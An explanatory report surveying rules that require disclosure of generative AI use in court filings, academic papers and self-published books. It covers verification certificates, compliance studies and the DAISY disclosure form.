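Colorado federal judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) requires every filing to contain "an AI Certification regarding the use, or non-use," of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. One of her two sample certificates states that the lawyers did not use generative AI for drafting. The other names ChatGPT and states that the client consented and that counsel manually reviewed all cited authority, but it does not identify any passages.

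Some courts require the same statement for very light use of AI as for heavy use. A standing order issued in October by the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) covers AI use "in any capacity" and prescribes a statement that begins "This document was generated with the assistance of" and then names the tool. A lawyer who asked a chatbot to shorten one paragraph would sign the same statement as a lawyer who had it write the whole brief. The first lawyer's statement would be technically correct but probably mislead most readers.

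Orders that cover all AI, not just generative AI, are broader still. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* notes that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to rank search results for decades. Lawyers may therefore use AI without knowing it, and may be unsure whether to disclose a routine search.

From January 1, 2027, a California law, SB 574, requires attorneys to disclose generative AI use to the court for documents they submit. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), the law does not specify what form the disclosure should take or how much AI involvement triggers it. Until courts give guidance, the law firm recommends a standard statement that lawyers can adapt for each filing.

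WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that anyone who uses AI to prepare, draft or review a filing in the Superior Court of Cherokee County, Georgia, must now disclose it and certify that their citations are accurate. The county adopted the rule after a murder case in Clayton County, also in the Atlanta area, in which a prosecutor admitted using AI to draft a proposed order for the judge and briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne. On appeal, the Georgia Supreme Court found citations to nonexistent cases in both the prosecution's filings and the trial court's order.

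### Identifying the passages

Several judges on the Court of International Trade require lawyers to mark what AI drafted. Restani, in *Order on Artificial Intelligence*, and Kelly, in *Order on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted nearly identical versions of Vaden's rule. A more recent version by Jennifer Choe-Groves (2025), in *Standing Order on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers any submission that contains "text drafted with the assistance of a generative AI program" in response to prompts. The filer must provide:

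- a notice that names the program, explains how the filer used it, and identifies "the specific portions of text that have been drafted"
- a certification that counsel or the party reviewed the text and legal research for accuracy
- a certification that using the program did not disclose confidential information without authorization.

The last requirement reflects the original purpose of these orders. Vaden issued his order because of concerns about confidentiality and data privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT’s Debut*. Marked passages are a poor guide to whether confidential information leaked, because that depends on what the lawyer typed into the chatbot. A lawyer could paste in a client's trade secrets and then use none of the reply.

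Pennsylvania magistrate judge José Arteaga requires filers to identify AI-generated portions, name the tools and certify that they checked all citations, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. An order in an Arizona federal case, *Cowan v. Board of Immigration Appeals*, was more exacting, requiring page and line numbers for every portion that AI had drafted in whole or in part.

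The Federal Court of Canada's court-wide notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains content created or generated directly by AI. The declaration can cover the whole document or only particular paragraphs. In the court's sample, the filer states that AI was "used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30".

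Paragraph numbers suit legal documents because lawyers already use them to refer to each other's arguments. They are also easy to give when a lawyer has pasted in a block of AI text. But a paragraph with one AI sentence gets the same mark as one a chatbot wrote entirely, and a brief that AI has worked on throughout would need a declaration for every paragraph.

As Yeary (2026) explains, Magistrate Judge Kang of the Northern District of California requires parties to name the AI tools they used, either in the document's title or caption, in a table before the main text, or in a separate notice. Parties must also keep records of which portions AI drafted, but they only have to show those records to the court if it asks.

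### Certifying that a person checked

Most of the new rules in 2026 focus on checking. The best-known is from the Tenth Circuit in Denver, the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind. The court published its new rules on November 20, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page.

Lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human verified the filing. According to РАПСИ's summary, the filer must make sure that every cited authority exists, that quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments they are cited for. The rule doesn't prohibit AI drafting.

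The sanctions can affect the outcome of a case. According to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026), the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision below. It can also impose monetary sanctions or make the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees. Both the lawyer and the client can face sanctions, and the lawyer can also face discipline, up to losing the right to practice in that court.

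State courts have moved in the same direction:

- **Connecticut.** Since June 2026, lawyers and self-represented filers have had to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violations can lead to case-ending sanctions.
- **Florida.** Since June 15, 2026, lawyers have had to certify that the decisions they cite exist and that they reference them accurately. The state's Supreme Court wanted to replace what it called a "patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations" in local courts, as Rabb reports.
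- **California.** Besides its disclosure duty, SB 574 prohibits filings with any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified". Arnold & Porter reads this as covering every citation, whether or not AI supplied it. Courts have not yet defined personal verification.
- **Pennsylvania.** A committee that advises the state Supreme Court was considering a verification requirement in November, according to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

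Another court in the Tenth Circuit, its Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, does not require a separate certificate. In *In re* (2025), the panel announced that parties are "singularly responsible for verifying the content and veracity of any pleading", whether or not they used generative AI to draft it. The panel treats the signature itself as the certification and does not accept blaming the AI program as a defense. If a pleading contains false or exaggerated material that appears to come from AI, the panel will strike the pleading and give the party 14 days to file a corrected one.

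### AI text that a lawyer has rewritten

Wang's order is unusually clear about revision, requiring the lawyer's certificate to cover any language drafted by AI "even if later edited by a human". This is in effect a first-author rule for AI-drafted text. It causes little trouble because the lawyer has to certify only that someone reviewed the language, so nobody has to decide which of the final words came from AI.

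The same question is harder to answer under Choe-Groves's order. AI text that a lawyer has reworded was still drafted "with the assistance of" AI, so the safest reading is that the filer must identify it. But the order does not specify how much rewriting, if any, would make a passage the lawyer's own. The Arizona order is clearer because it expressly covers text that AI drafted only in part.

In Canada's Federal Court, whether lawyers must disclose AI use depends on how they used it. The court's notice requires a declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". It exempts AI that only suggests changes to, or critiques, content a human has already created, if the human can then "consider and manually implement the changes".

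Suppose a lawyer puts the clinic sentence in a Canadian filing. If a chatbot rewrites the sentence and the lawyer pastes in the result, the lawyer may need to declare it because the chatbot supplied the wording directly. If the chatbot suggests the same changes and the lawyer types them in, the exemption appears to apply, even though the resulting sentence is identical.

*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video for lawyers in which Alan Diner, a judge of the court, gave more examples. His test is whether AI is doing something lawyers would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague.

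| Use of AI | Declaration needed? |
|---|---|
| Copying a chatbot's text into a submission | Yes |
| Asking for the leading cases on an issue, then checking them | Yes |
| Asking how strong the other side's argument is, then copying parts of the answer | Yes |
| Having AI translate a decision into French or English | Yes |
| Translating it oneself and using AI for minor touch-ups | No |
| Checking grammar and spelling | No |

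In the second example, a lawyer must declare AI use if a chatbot finds a case, even if the lawyer writes every word of the paragraph about it. Diner's test depends on the role AI played, and a statement such as "AI suggested cases for the argument on delay" would describe that role better than a paragraph number.

Paul Crampton, the court's chief justice at the time, recognized a similar problem with cuts. Asked about judges' own drafting, he said that using AI to shorten a draft from 30 pages to 15 would need careful thought because it starts to affect "the substantive content of the decision itself" (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Labels on AI-written passages would not show such cuts, because deleted text leaves no words to label.

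### Asking for the prompts

When a filing looks suspicious, a court may want to know how the party produced it. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit ordered Rashonna Moore, who was representing herself in an employment case, to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used to prepare her brief. She responded more than two weeks after the deadline and did not explain the delay.

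The brief contained eleven citations to nonexistent decisions and misrepresented others, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. The court could see those errors without knowing who had written the surrounding sentences. Prompts and outputs could help show, for example, whether a chatbot invented a case or a person misread a real one. The court affirmed the dismissal of Moore's claims because she had missed a filing deadline, and it also dismissed the appeal as an alternative sanction. She must make statements under penalty of perjury in future filings in that court.

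Under Canada's notice, disclosure for expert evidence is also about process. Expert reports are exempt from the paragraph declaration because the court expects experts to disclose AI use in the summary of their methodology. This is sensible because an expert might have AI select the data or run the analysis and then write every word of the report. A list of AI-written paragraphs would omit the AI use that affected the conclusion.

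### How often do lawyers comply?

The best evidence comes from Canada, where compliance appears to be extremely low. The Federal Court introduced its disclosure requirement in December 2023. Schmitz reported that by November 2024 the court had received two declarations, in a year when it expected about 24,000 cases. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* gives Crampton's final count for 2024 as "three or four" declarations in almost 28,000 filings, or at most one in about 7,000.

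Crampton offered three explanations: lawyers were not using AI for their submissions, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. Schmitz reports that Crampton later said more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. Those lawyers may use it for other work or only in exempt ways, such as checking grammar. Still, it seems unlikely that only three or four filings in a year needed a declaration.

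A court usually discovers undeclared use of AI only when something else goes wrong. In *Hussein v Canada*, two fake citations exposed an immigration lawyer's use of AI. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, he admitted it only after the court had issued four directions, which the judge considered "an attempt to mislead the Court". The lawyer had to pay $100 personally. Crampton warned that larger penalties and contempt proceedings could follow, but a lawyer who pastes in an accurate AI paragraph without declaring it runs little risk of either.

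US courts have found violations too, though these cases do not show how many filers comply. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found that AI use in a series of filings breached both Rule 11 and the court's own guidelines on disclosure and certification. It concluded that others had trusted the filings but nobody had verified them. In New York, Judge Vernon Broderick reminded a self-represented plaintiff of his disclosure and verification rule after finding two invented quotations in a letter, according to Ropes & Gray's *New York*.

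### Does disclosure add anything to a signature?

Critics of disclosure rules argue that lawyers' existing duties are enough. The Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 over fake citations from ChatGPT, and its opinion called confirming that cited cases exist and support the argument "an attorney's fundamental duty to the court" (Colorado Politics, 2026). A case invented by a person is just as false as one invented by AI. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman therefore sees no convincing reason to require a declaration when a human has properly verified the content.

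In 2023, the Illinois magistrate judge Gabriel Fuentes was one of the first judges to require disclosure when he ordered filers to say which AI tool they had used and how. According to Mondaq, he also wrote in the order that he would presume from a Rule 11 signature that the filers, as "living, breathing, thinking human beings", had read all the cited authorities.

Supporters reply that disclosure helps others see where to look. Crampton told CBA National that opponents who know about AI use may examine each citation more carefully instead of assuming that the case exists and supports the point. Diner hopes that opposing counsel will do most of this checking. Disclosure helps only modestly with invented cases, because a database search will usually expose them. It may be more useful when a case is real but does not support the argument, since finding that error means reading the decision.

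This benefit depends on honest and fairly selective disclosure. Lawyers who don't check their citations may not bother with a declaration either, and if nearly every brief carries one, declarations no longer help anyone choose which brief to check first. Paragraph numbers in a declaration could narrow the search, but they could also lead readers to overlook an error in a paragraph that a lawyer wrote from a chatbot's bad research.

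A certificate might also make people more careful before they file. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked properly. Signing a statement about the cited cases is a more specific reminder to check them than signing the brief. This reminder may matter most for people representing themselves, who do not have a lawyer's professional duties and may never have heard of Rule 11.

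Some legal scholars worry that court orders on AI discourage lawyers and self-represented people from using helpful tools, as Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* discusses. Requiring disclosure may have this effect, but checking every citation avoids it. In May 2024, the Federal Court of Canada tried to reassure filers by promising that a declaration of AI use would not in itself count against them. Six months later, it had received only two declarations.

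There is little evidence yet that any of these rules reduces errors. According to Henderson, Charlotin found that court cases involving invented citations fell worldwide in 2026, but he attributes the decline to greater awareness of hallucinations and better language models. Court rules may have contributed to that awareness. Enforcement of the Tenth Circuit's rule and California's law cannot have contributed, since neither takes effect until January.

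## What do journals and conferences ask authors to disclose?

Academic publishers, like courts, mostly ask for a statement about AI use instead of asking for AI-written passages to be marked. Publishers disagree about whether authors must disclose AI that only improved the wording, which is the use authors report most often.

### The main rules

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which asks authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. It covers editing as well as drafting. Each journal writes its own policy. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, for example, adapts ICMJE's recommendations and asks authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the submitted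 work.

The *Science* journals banned text written by ChatGPT in 2023 and reversed the ban that November. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, authors then had to give the full prompt in the methods section. That is easy for a single request, but if an author and a chatbot have revised a paper fifty times, the full prompt would be a long transcript. The current rules treat each use of AI separately, according to Manusights, a vendor of manuscript services.

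The table compares these rules with those of two large publishers, Elsevier and Springer Nature (which publishes *Nature*), and two societies, ACM (computing) and ACL (language processing). It draws on Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) and Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. The ACL row describes the 2024 policy, which ACL has since revised.

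| Rules | What authors disclose | Where | AI language editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | The tool and its purpose | Depends on the journal | Covered by the general principle |
| *Science* | Drafting, translation, data analysis and code that changes what a program does | Acknowledgments or methods, plus the cover letter | Exempt |
| Springer Nature | Any use of generative AI | A declaration at the end, with research uses in the methods | Authors should declare it |
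| Elsevier | The tool, its purpose and the authors' oversight | A separate section before the references, with research uses in the methods | Only basic checks are exempt |
| ACM | AI use in the research itself | In the paper | Exempt, along with all other AI-assisted writing |
| ACL | Content that AI helped to write | Acknowledgments | Only proofreading is exempt |

### When does copy-editing become writing?

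Publishers have changed their policies on AI copy-editing in different directions. Springer's older page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, did not require authors to disclose AI-assisted copy-editing, which could include changes of wording but not "generative editorial work". Springer Nature now tells authors to declare it. It also treats polishing as low-risk and "extensive copy editing" as a reason for caution, depending on whether the changes could affect interpretation, framing or emphasis.

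In 2023, ACL exempted tools that only help with language, including paraphrasing and polishing, from disclosure. In 2024, it limited the exemption to tools that only help with proofreading. ACM, by contrast, has loosened its rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* used to exempt AI that improved an author's existing text much as Grammarly would. Since June 2026, authors have not had to disclose AI-assisted writing of any kind, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026).

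Suppose an AI system changed "The clinic saw fewer patients" to "Patient visits to the clinic fell" and made similar changes throughout a paper's discussion section. The authors would have to declare this at *Nature* but probably not at *Science*, where it would count as refining the language. At Elsevier, it would depend on whether the changes to sentence structure were "substantive". Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, says that authors should also disclose substantive changes to organization or content, but does not give a minimum amount.

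Repeated editing makes such a line harder to apply because small changes add up. Suppose an author asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph eight times, and each time it replaces a random 10% of the words. Each round looks like a light edit, but by the end the chatbot has replaced about 57% of the original words (1 − 0.9⁸). An author who compares each version only with the previous one could honestly conclude that the exemption applies, but would probably conclude otherwise after comparing the first version with the last.

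The exemptions also tend to be written for text that was the author's to begin with. ACL's 2023 rule exempted polishing "the author's original content". If a chatbot drafts a paragraph, the author rewrites half of it, and the chatbot then corrects the grammar, the last step is copy-editing only if the paragraph now counts as the author's. Deciding whether it does requires a labelling rule, even though the author only has to write a general statement.

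*Science* also draws an odd line between translation and language editing. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has AI translate it must declare that. If the same researcher writes in poor English and has AI fix every sentence, that may count as refining the language, which is exempt. Cambridge University Press draws its line by length, exempting AI suggestions of single words or brief phrases but not generated text or translation. This rule is clearer for a single suggestion, but an author can accept hundreds of brief phrases.

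ACM anticipated the problem in an earlier policy, promising an update as the line between generative AI and ordinary word processors "becomes blurred". Once a policy drops disclosure for writing, authors no longer have to draw that line, but they do have to separate writing from research. For example, a chatbot asked to improve a paper's style changes the finding if it replaces "is associated with" with "causes".

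### How close do the rules come to marking passages?

Some publishers ask authors to say roughly where they used AI. ACL gives the example "Section 3 was written with inputs from ChatGPT", and IEEE's rule is similar. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to state which elements of the work AI generated. An element could be a figure, a dataset or a paragraph, so authors have to decide how precise to be.

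Asiacrypt's *Policy on use of AI tools by authors*, from a cryptography conference, comes closest to having authors mark AI-generated passages. If an AI system generated only a few phrases or sentences, authors can add a footnote to the relevant section and a general disclaimer in the acknowledgments. For larger amounts, the kind of section matters, since generating part of a literature review is different from generating new results.

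Elsevier recommends that authors keep a record of the AI tools they used, which may include logs, prompts, AI outputs and drafts with tracked changes, and be able to show documentation to editors who ask. It doesn't ask authors to mark AI passages, but these records are the evidence they would need to identify them. Readers get a short statement and the history stays available on request, as with Magistrate Judge Kang's order in California.

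### What computer scientists expect and do

Computer science conferences often base their AI disclosure rules on those of professional societies. For *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Mohapatra and Pruthi checked 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had AI disclosure policies. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from a society's policy, including 21 that linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's. They last checked in May 2026, just before ACM changed its rules, so some of these conferences may now ask for disclosures that the ACM policy they point to no longer requires.

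The societies' policies had changed only one to four times since early 2023, and the revisions were minor. Mohapatra and Pruthi report that none gave specific guidance on which details a disclosure must contain. That seems too harsh on IEEE, which asks authors to state which AI system they used, in which sections, and at what level. But the general complaint is fair, since an author told only to "fully disclose" AI use can reasonably write one sentence or a page.

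Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95, but participants disagreed widely. Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to find and classify 13,867 disclosures in papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and papers accepted by the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025.

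| Task | Average rating | Share of ICLR disclosures | Share of EMNLP disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | About 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

The AI tasks that readers care about most appear least often in disclosures. This doesn't prove that authors are hiding them, since many more people use AI to polish a paper than to create a dataset. But most disclosures cover tasks that readers consider fairly unimportant.

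Drafting part of a paper scored just under 3, only about half a point more than editing one. The amount of human involvement mattered more. Ratings were about 0.9 points higher when participants imagined an AI system doing most of the work under loose supervision than when they imagined a person doing most of it and checking the output closely. A label on a passage would show that an AI system wrote it, but not how closely anyone had supervised the writing.

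In a survey, 71% of participants expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work in the disclosure statement, and 62% expected a description of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted to know which model the authors had used. The participants volunteered, so they may have had stronger views than most of their colleagues. In practice, 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures accepted responsibility.

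Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same three-paragraph disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It included every detail readers expected, but the people who submitted it could hardly all have used AI in exactly the same way. The papers didn't share authors, and an AI detector flagged the disclosure itself as AI-generated.

### How many authors disclose?

In most fields, disclosure is much rarer. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI use, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. One of those two, a medical education journal, explained that its editors couldn't screen for AI consistently.

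He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. To compare this with actual use, they estimated how much AI text the papers' abstracts contained. Their method treats the adjectives in a large group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI vocabulary:

*P*(*w*) = (1 − *α*) × *H*(*w*) + *α* × *A*(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is how often the adjective *w* appears in the group, *H*(*w*) and *A*(*w*) are how often it appears in human and AI text, and *α* is the AI share. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the group's sentences. Then *α* is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. The software finds the value of *α* that best fits all the adjectives.

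The estimated AI share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. In the first quarter of 2025, that share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which He and Bu read as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. But the method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and many policies exempt light editing, so some of the missing disclosures were probably never required.

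The count of 76 could also be too low. The researchers' software looked for names such as "ChatGPT", general terms for AI, and phrases such as "edited with", and a language model then checked the results. It could have missed several kinds of disclosure:

- Some journals collect disclosures in cover letters or submission systems, which don't appear in published papers.
- He and Bu describe the 76 disclosures as being in the methods or acknowledgments, but Elsevier asks for a separate section.
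- The pattern for recognizing the heading of an AI declaration expected "AI" to come before "declaration". Elsevier's recommended heading begins "Declaration of generative AI", so it doesn't fit, although the other search terms could still have found the statement below it.
- Converting PDFs to text sometimes introduced errors.

These problems could change the count considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Publication also takes months, so many of the papers were probably written before their journal had a policy.

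Disclosure seems to be increasing. In He and Bu's sample, the rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. However, the sample had only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the later figure represents at most about 19 disclosures. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two later research letters on medical journals, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of medical education articles.

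| Papers | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Published papers in many fields, first quarter of 2025 | 0.43% |
| More than 2,000 medical education articles | About 2.5% |
| Submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals | 3.3% to 5.7% |
| Papers accepted by EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

These figures come from different fields and count different things, so they don't form a trend. The two conferences stand out partly because computer scientists are more used to AI tools. Both conferences also prompted authors to disclose AI use, EMNLP with a submission checklist and ICLR by encouraging a separate section on it. Authors seem more likely to disclose when asked directly, though no study has tested this by giving similar authors different forms.

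Even the medical rates are far below Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 89% of recent biomedical papers had some AI help.

### Why do authors stay silent?

Ahmetoglu and colleagues discussed disclosure with 11 academics, including several journal editors and conference chairs. Eight had never written a disclosure statement. One editor, a professor of sports and health, said of using AI to improve her language that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the session she remembered that she had also used AI to come up with paper titles.

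This fits a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite. The survey found that authors may not disclose their AI use because they have decided for themselves that it is appropriate, or because using AI has become normal. An author who considers a chatbot as ordinary as a spelling checker may see no reason to mention using one.

STM (2025), an association of academic publishers, acknowledges that guidelines have not kept up with the technology, leaving authors unsure what is required of them. Science Editor argues that many researchers misunderstand or ignore the disclosure requirement because publishers ask for a generic declaration regardless of how risky the AI use was.

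Some of the academics in the discussions did not see the purpose of disclosure. A mathematician asked how anyone would catch an author who used AI without declaring it, and whether journals even wanted to. Others planned to keep their statements general or mention only substantial use because they worried about how readers would react. A participant who had worked as an editor and conference chair said that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" could hide much more.

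Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that researchers who disclose using AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language. They suggest hiding disclosures of language help until peer review is over.

### A form that asks the questions

Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed DAISY, an online form that turns an author's answers into a disclosure statement. The author rates AI use as none, low, medium or high in each of six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each activity, the author can add a note on what the AI did and where. The author also reports which tools they used, what data they gave the tools, and how people checked the results.

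In a test of DAISY, 31 academics each chose a paper they had worked on. They wrote a disclosure for it without help, filled in the form, and then edited the statement that DAISY produced. The researchers checked each version for six details that publishers ask for.

| Detail | Written without DAISY | Produced by DAISY | Edited by the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
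| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Extent of AI use | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Authors' responsibility | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| **Average number of details, out of 6** | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |

The low scores in the first column are surprising because the participants had just read a definition that mentioned most of these details. DAISY's higher scores are less surprising, since the researchers designed the form to collect those details. Everyone also wrote their own statement before using DAISY, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

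Before using the form, one participant reported only grammar edits with ChatGPT. Afterward, the same person also reported drafting or rewriting text "in a few places" and generating or revising several figures or tables. Another thought no disclosure was necessary until the form's questions made them think about their translation tools and grammar checkers. These examples suggest the form can help people remember or recognize AI use, although nobody checked whether the statements were accurate.

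Participants were no less comfortable with the more detailed statements. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their comfort with submitting the statement at 6.7 without DAISY and 8.0 for the edited DAISY version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine preferred their own statement, and seven preferred DAISY's unedited text, which one person thought sounded "like a robot".

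DAISY's answers about location are much less precise than marked passages. "In a few places in the manuscript" counted as saying where AI was used, but a reader couldn't use it to find those places. One participant worried that reviewers might misinterpret a word like "few".

### Describing what AI did

DAISY produces a role-based statement, which lists the tasks AI performed without marking any text. The statement resembles CRediT, a list of 14 contributor roles that many journals use to show what each human author did. The roles include developing the idea, writing software, analyzing data, drafting the paper and revising it. Weaver's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which DAISY draws on, adapts such a list to AI.

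Another scheme, GAIDeT, sorts the tasks researchers give to AI into broad and detailed categories and indicates how much human oversight each requires. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) compares these schemes with a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini, who would require disclosure only when AI use is "intentional and substantial" because it affects the study's conclusions or directly shapes the text. Disclosure would be optional for editing and brainstorming and unnecessary for incidental uses such as phrase suggestions.

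Role-based statements can cover contributions that leave no words to mark. If a chatbot's question reminded the author of the closed bridge, the author could state that AI helped identify possible explanations for the fall in clinic visits. The author could also report that AI shortened the discussion, suggested a statistical test or reorganized the paper. Marking passages could not show any of this if the author typed the final text.

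These statements are also easier to apply to repeatedly edited text. The author can report that AI and people both drafted and edited text, without deciding who wrote the clinic sentence. The boundary between drafting and editing is still unclear, but an author who isn't sure can select both.

Selecting a role doesn't show how much the AI's work mattered. Mirończuk's example is asking a model for a list of possible references. The request can be routine if the author evaluates each source and looks for others, but it can shape the argument if the author lets the list determine which sources count. The same role would appear in both disclosure statements, and neither would show whether the authors could defend the resulting claims.

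The main detail missing from a general disclosure is where the AI-written text is, so a reviewer who learns that AI drafted part of a 30-page paper doesn't know which part to check for invented facts. A statement such as "AI assisted with drafting" is also harder to disprove than a claim about a particular paragraph. Authors can provide some of this detail where a section has a clear history. For example, they can use DAISY's notes to say that AI translated the discussion or generated the first draft of the literature review.

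## What must authors tell booksellers and copyright offices?

Booksellers and publishers usually want one answer about AI use for the whole book. The US Copyright Office needs to know which parts AI wrote, because copyright protects only what a person created.

### Amazon's two categories

Authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, must tell the company if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. They don't have to report "AI-assisted" content. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* define the two categories for text as follows:

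- **AI-generated:** An AI tool created the actual text. It stays in this category "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards".
- **AI-assisted:** The author created the text and used AI to edit, refine or otherwise improve it, or used AI for ideas and then wrote the text alone.

This is the first-author rule, applied to books. European drafters have tried a similar pair of categories for published text.

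Suppose two doctors each publish a memoir that includes the clinic sentence. The first doctor wrote a full draft and had a chatbot reword every sentence. The second had a chatbot write the draft from notes and then personally reworded every sentence. The two books happen to end up almost identical. Only the second doctor must report AI-generated text to Amazon, although a chatbot chose much of the final wording in the first doctor's book.

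The rule is easy to apply when there was a clear first draft. If an author and a chatbot wrote alternate paragraphs of a chapter and then revised each other's work for weeks, the safest answer is that the chapter contains AI-generated text, because the guidelines set no minimum amount. An AI translation also counts as AI-generated, even if the author wrote the entire original.

Readers don't see what authors tell Amazon. The guidelines require authors to inform Amazon but don't mention informing customers. Self Pub Hub's *KDP AI Rules 2026* reports that Amazon uses the information internally and puts no label on the book's page.

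Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares the live page with 94 archived copies and finds the same wording since September 20, 2023, despite a report that Amazon had tightened the rule this year. Amazon did cut the number of books an author can upload, a limit that works whether or not authors answer the AI question honestly. Holloway's *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (2026) explains that Amazon lowered the limit in September to two titles per format a week to reduce the flood of AI-generated books.

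Many authors have AI use to report. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that ran 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon through an AI detector. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the prose in 2,880 of them (20%) and more than half in 2,168. These figures don't show how many authors broke Amazon's rule, because a detector could also flag the first doctor's memoir, which Amazon treats as AI-assisted.

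The novelist Coral Hart, who told the Guardian she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose their use of it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

### Certifying that a person wrote the book

The Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, offers its members a Human Authored mark to show readers that a person wrote the book. The Guild would prefer labels on AI-generated books and has campaigned for them since 2023, but it created the mark for members to use in the meantime.

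According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, a certified book can contain only a very small amount of text that AI generated or modified. Authors can use a spelling or grammar checker that corrects individual words. They can also have AI produce the index or suggest a title, but they can't have AI rewrite full sentences.

The first doctor's memoir would therefore fail, even though Amazon would ask nothing about it. The second doctor's might pass a strict reading if none of the chatbot's wording survived. But under the FAQ, using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the "spirit" of the scheme even if no AI text remains, and AI outlining is allowed only "at a very high level". The Authors Guild was less strict in its March 2026 announcement, which stated that outlining and brainstorming with AI do not disqualify a book, so an author who relied on the announcement could break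 the FAQ's rule.

The Guild does not vet the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It verifies authors' identities, limits how many new titles each can register in a year, and has them sign an agreement that the book qualifies. An author who lies breaches the contract and infringes the Guild's trademark. The Guild compares this to the warranties in an ordinary publishing contract, which publishers don't check in advance either. The comparison is fair, but someone still has to discover the lie, and a reader can examine only the finished text.

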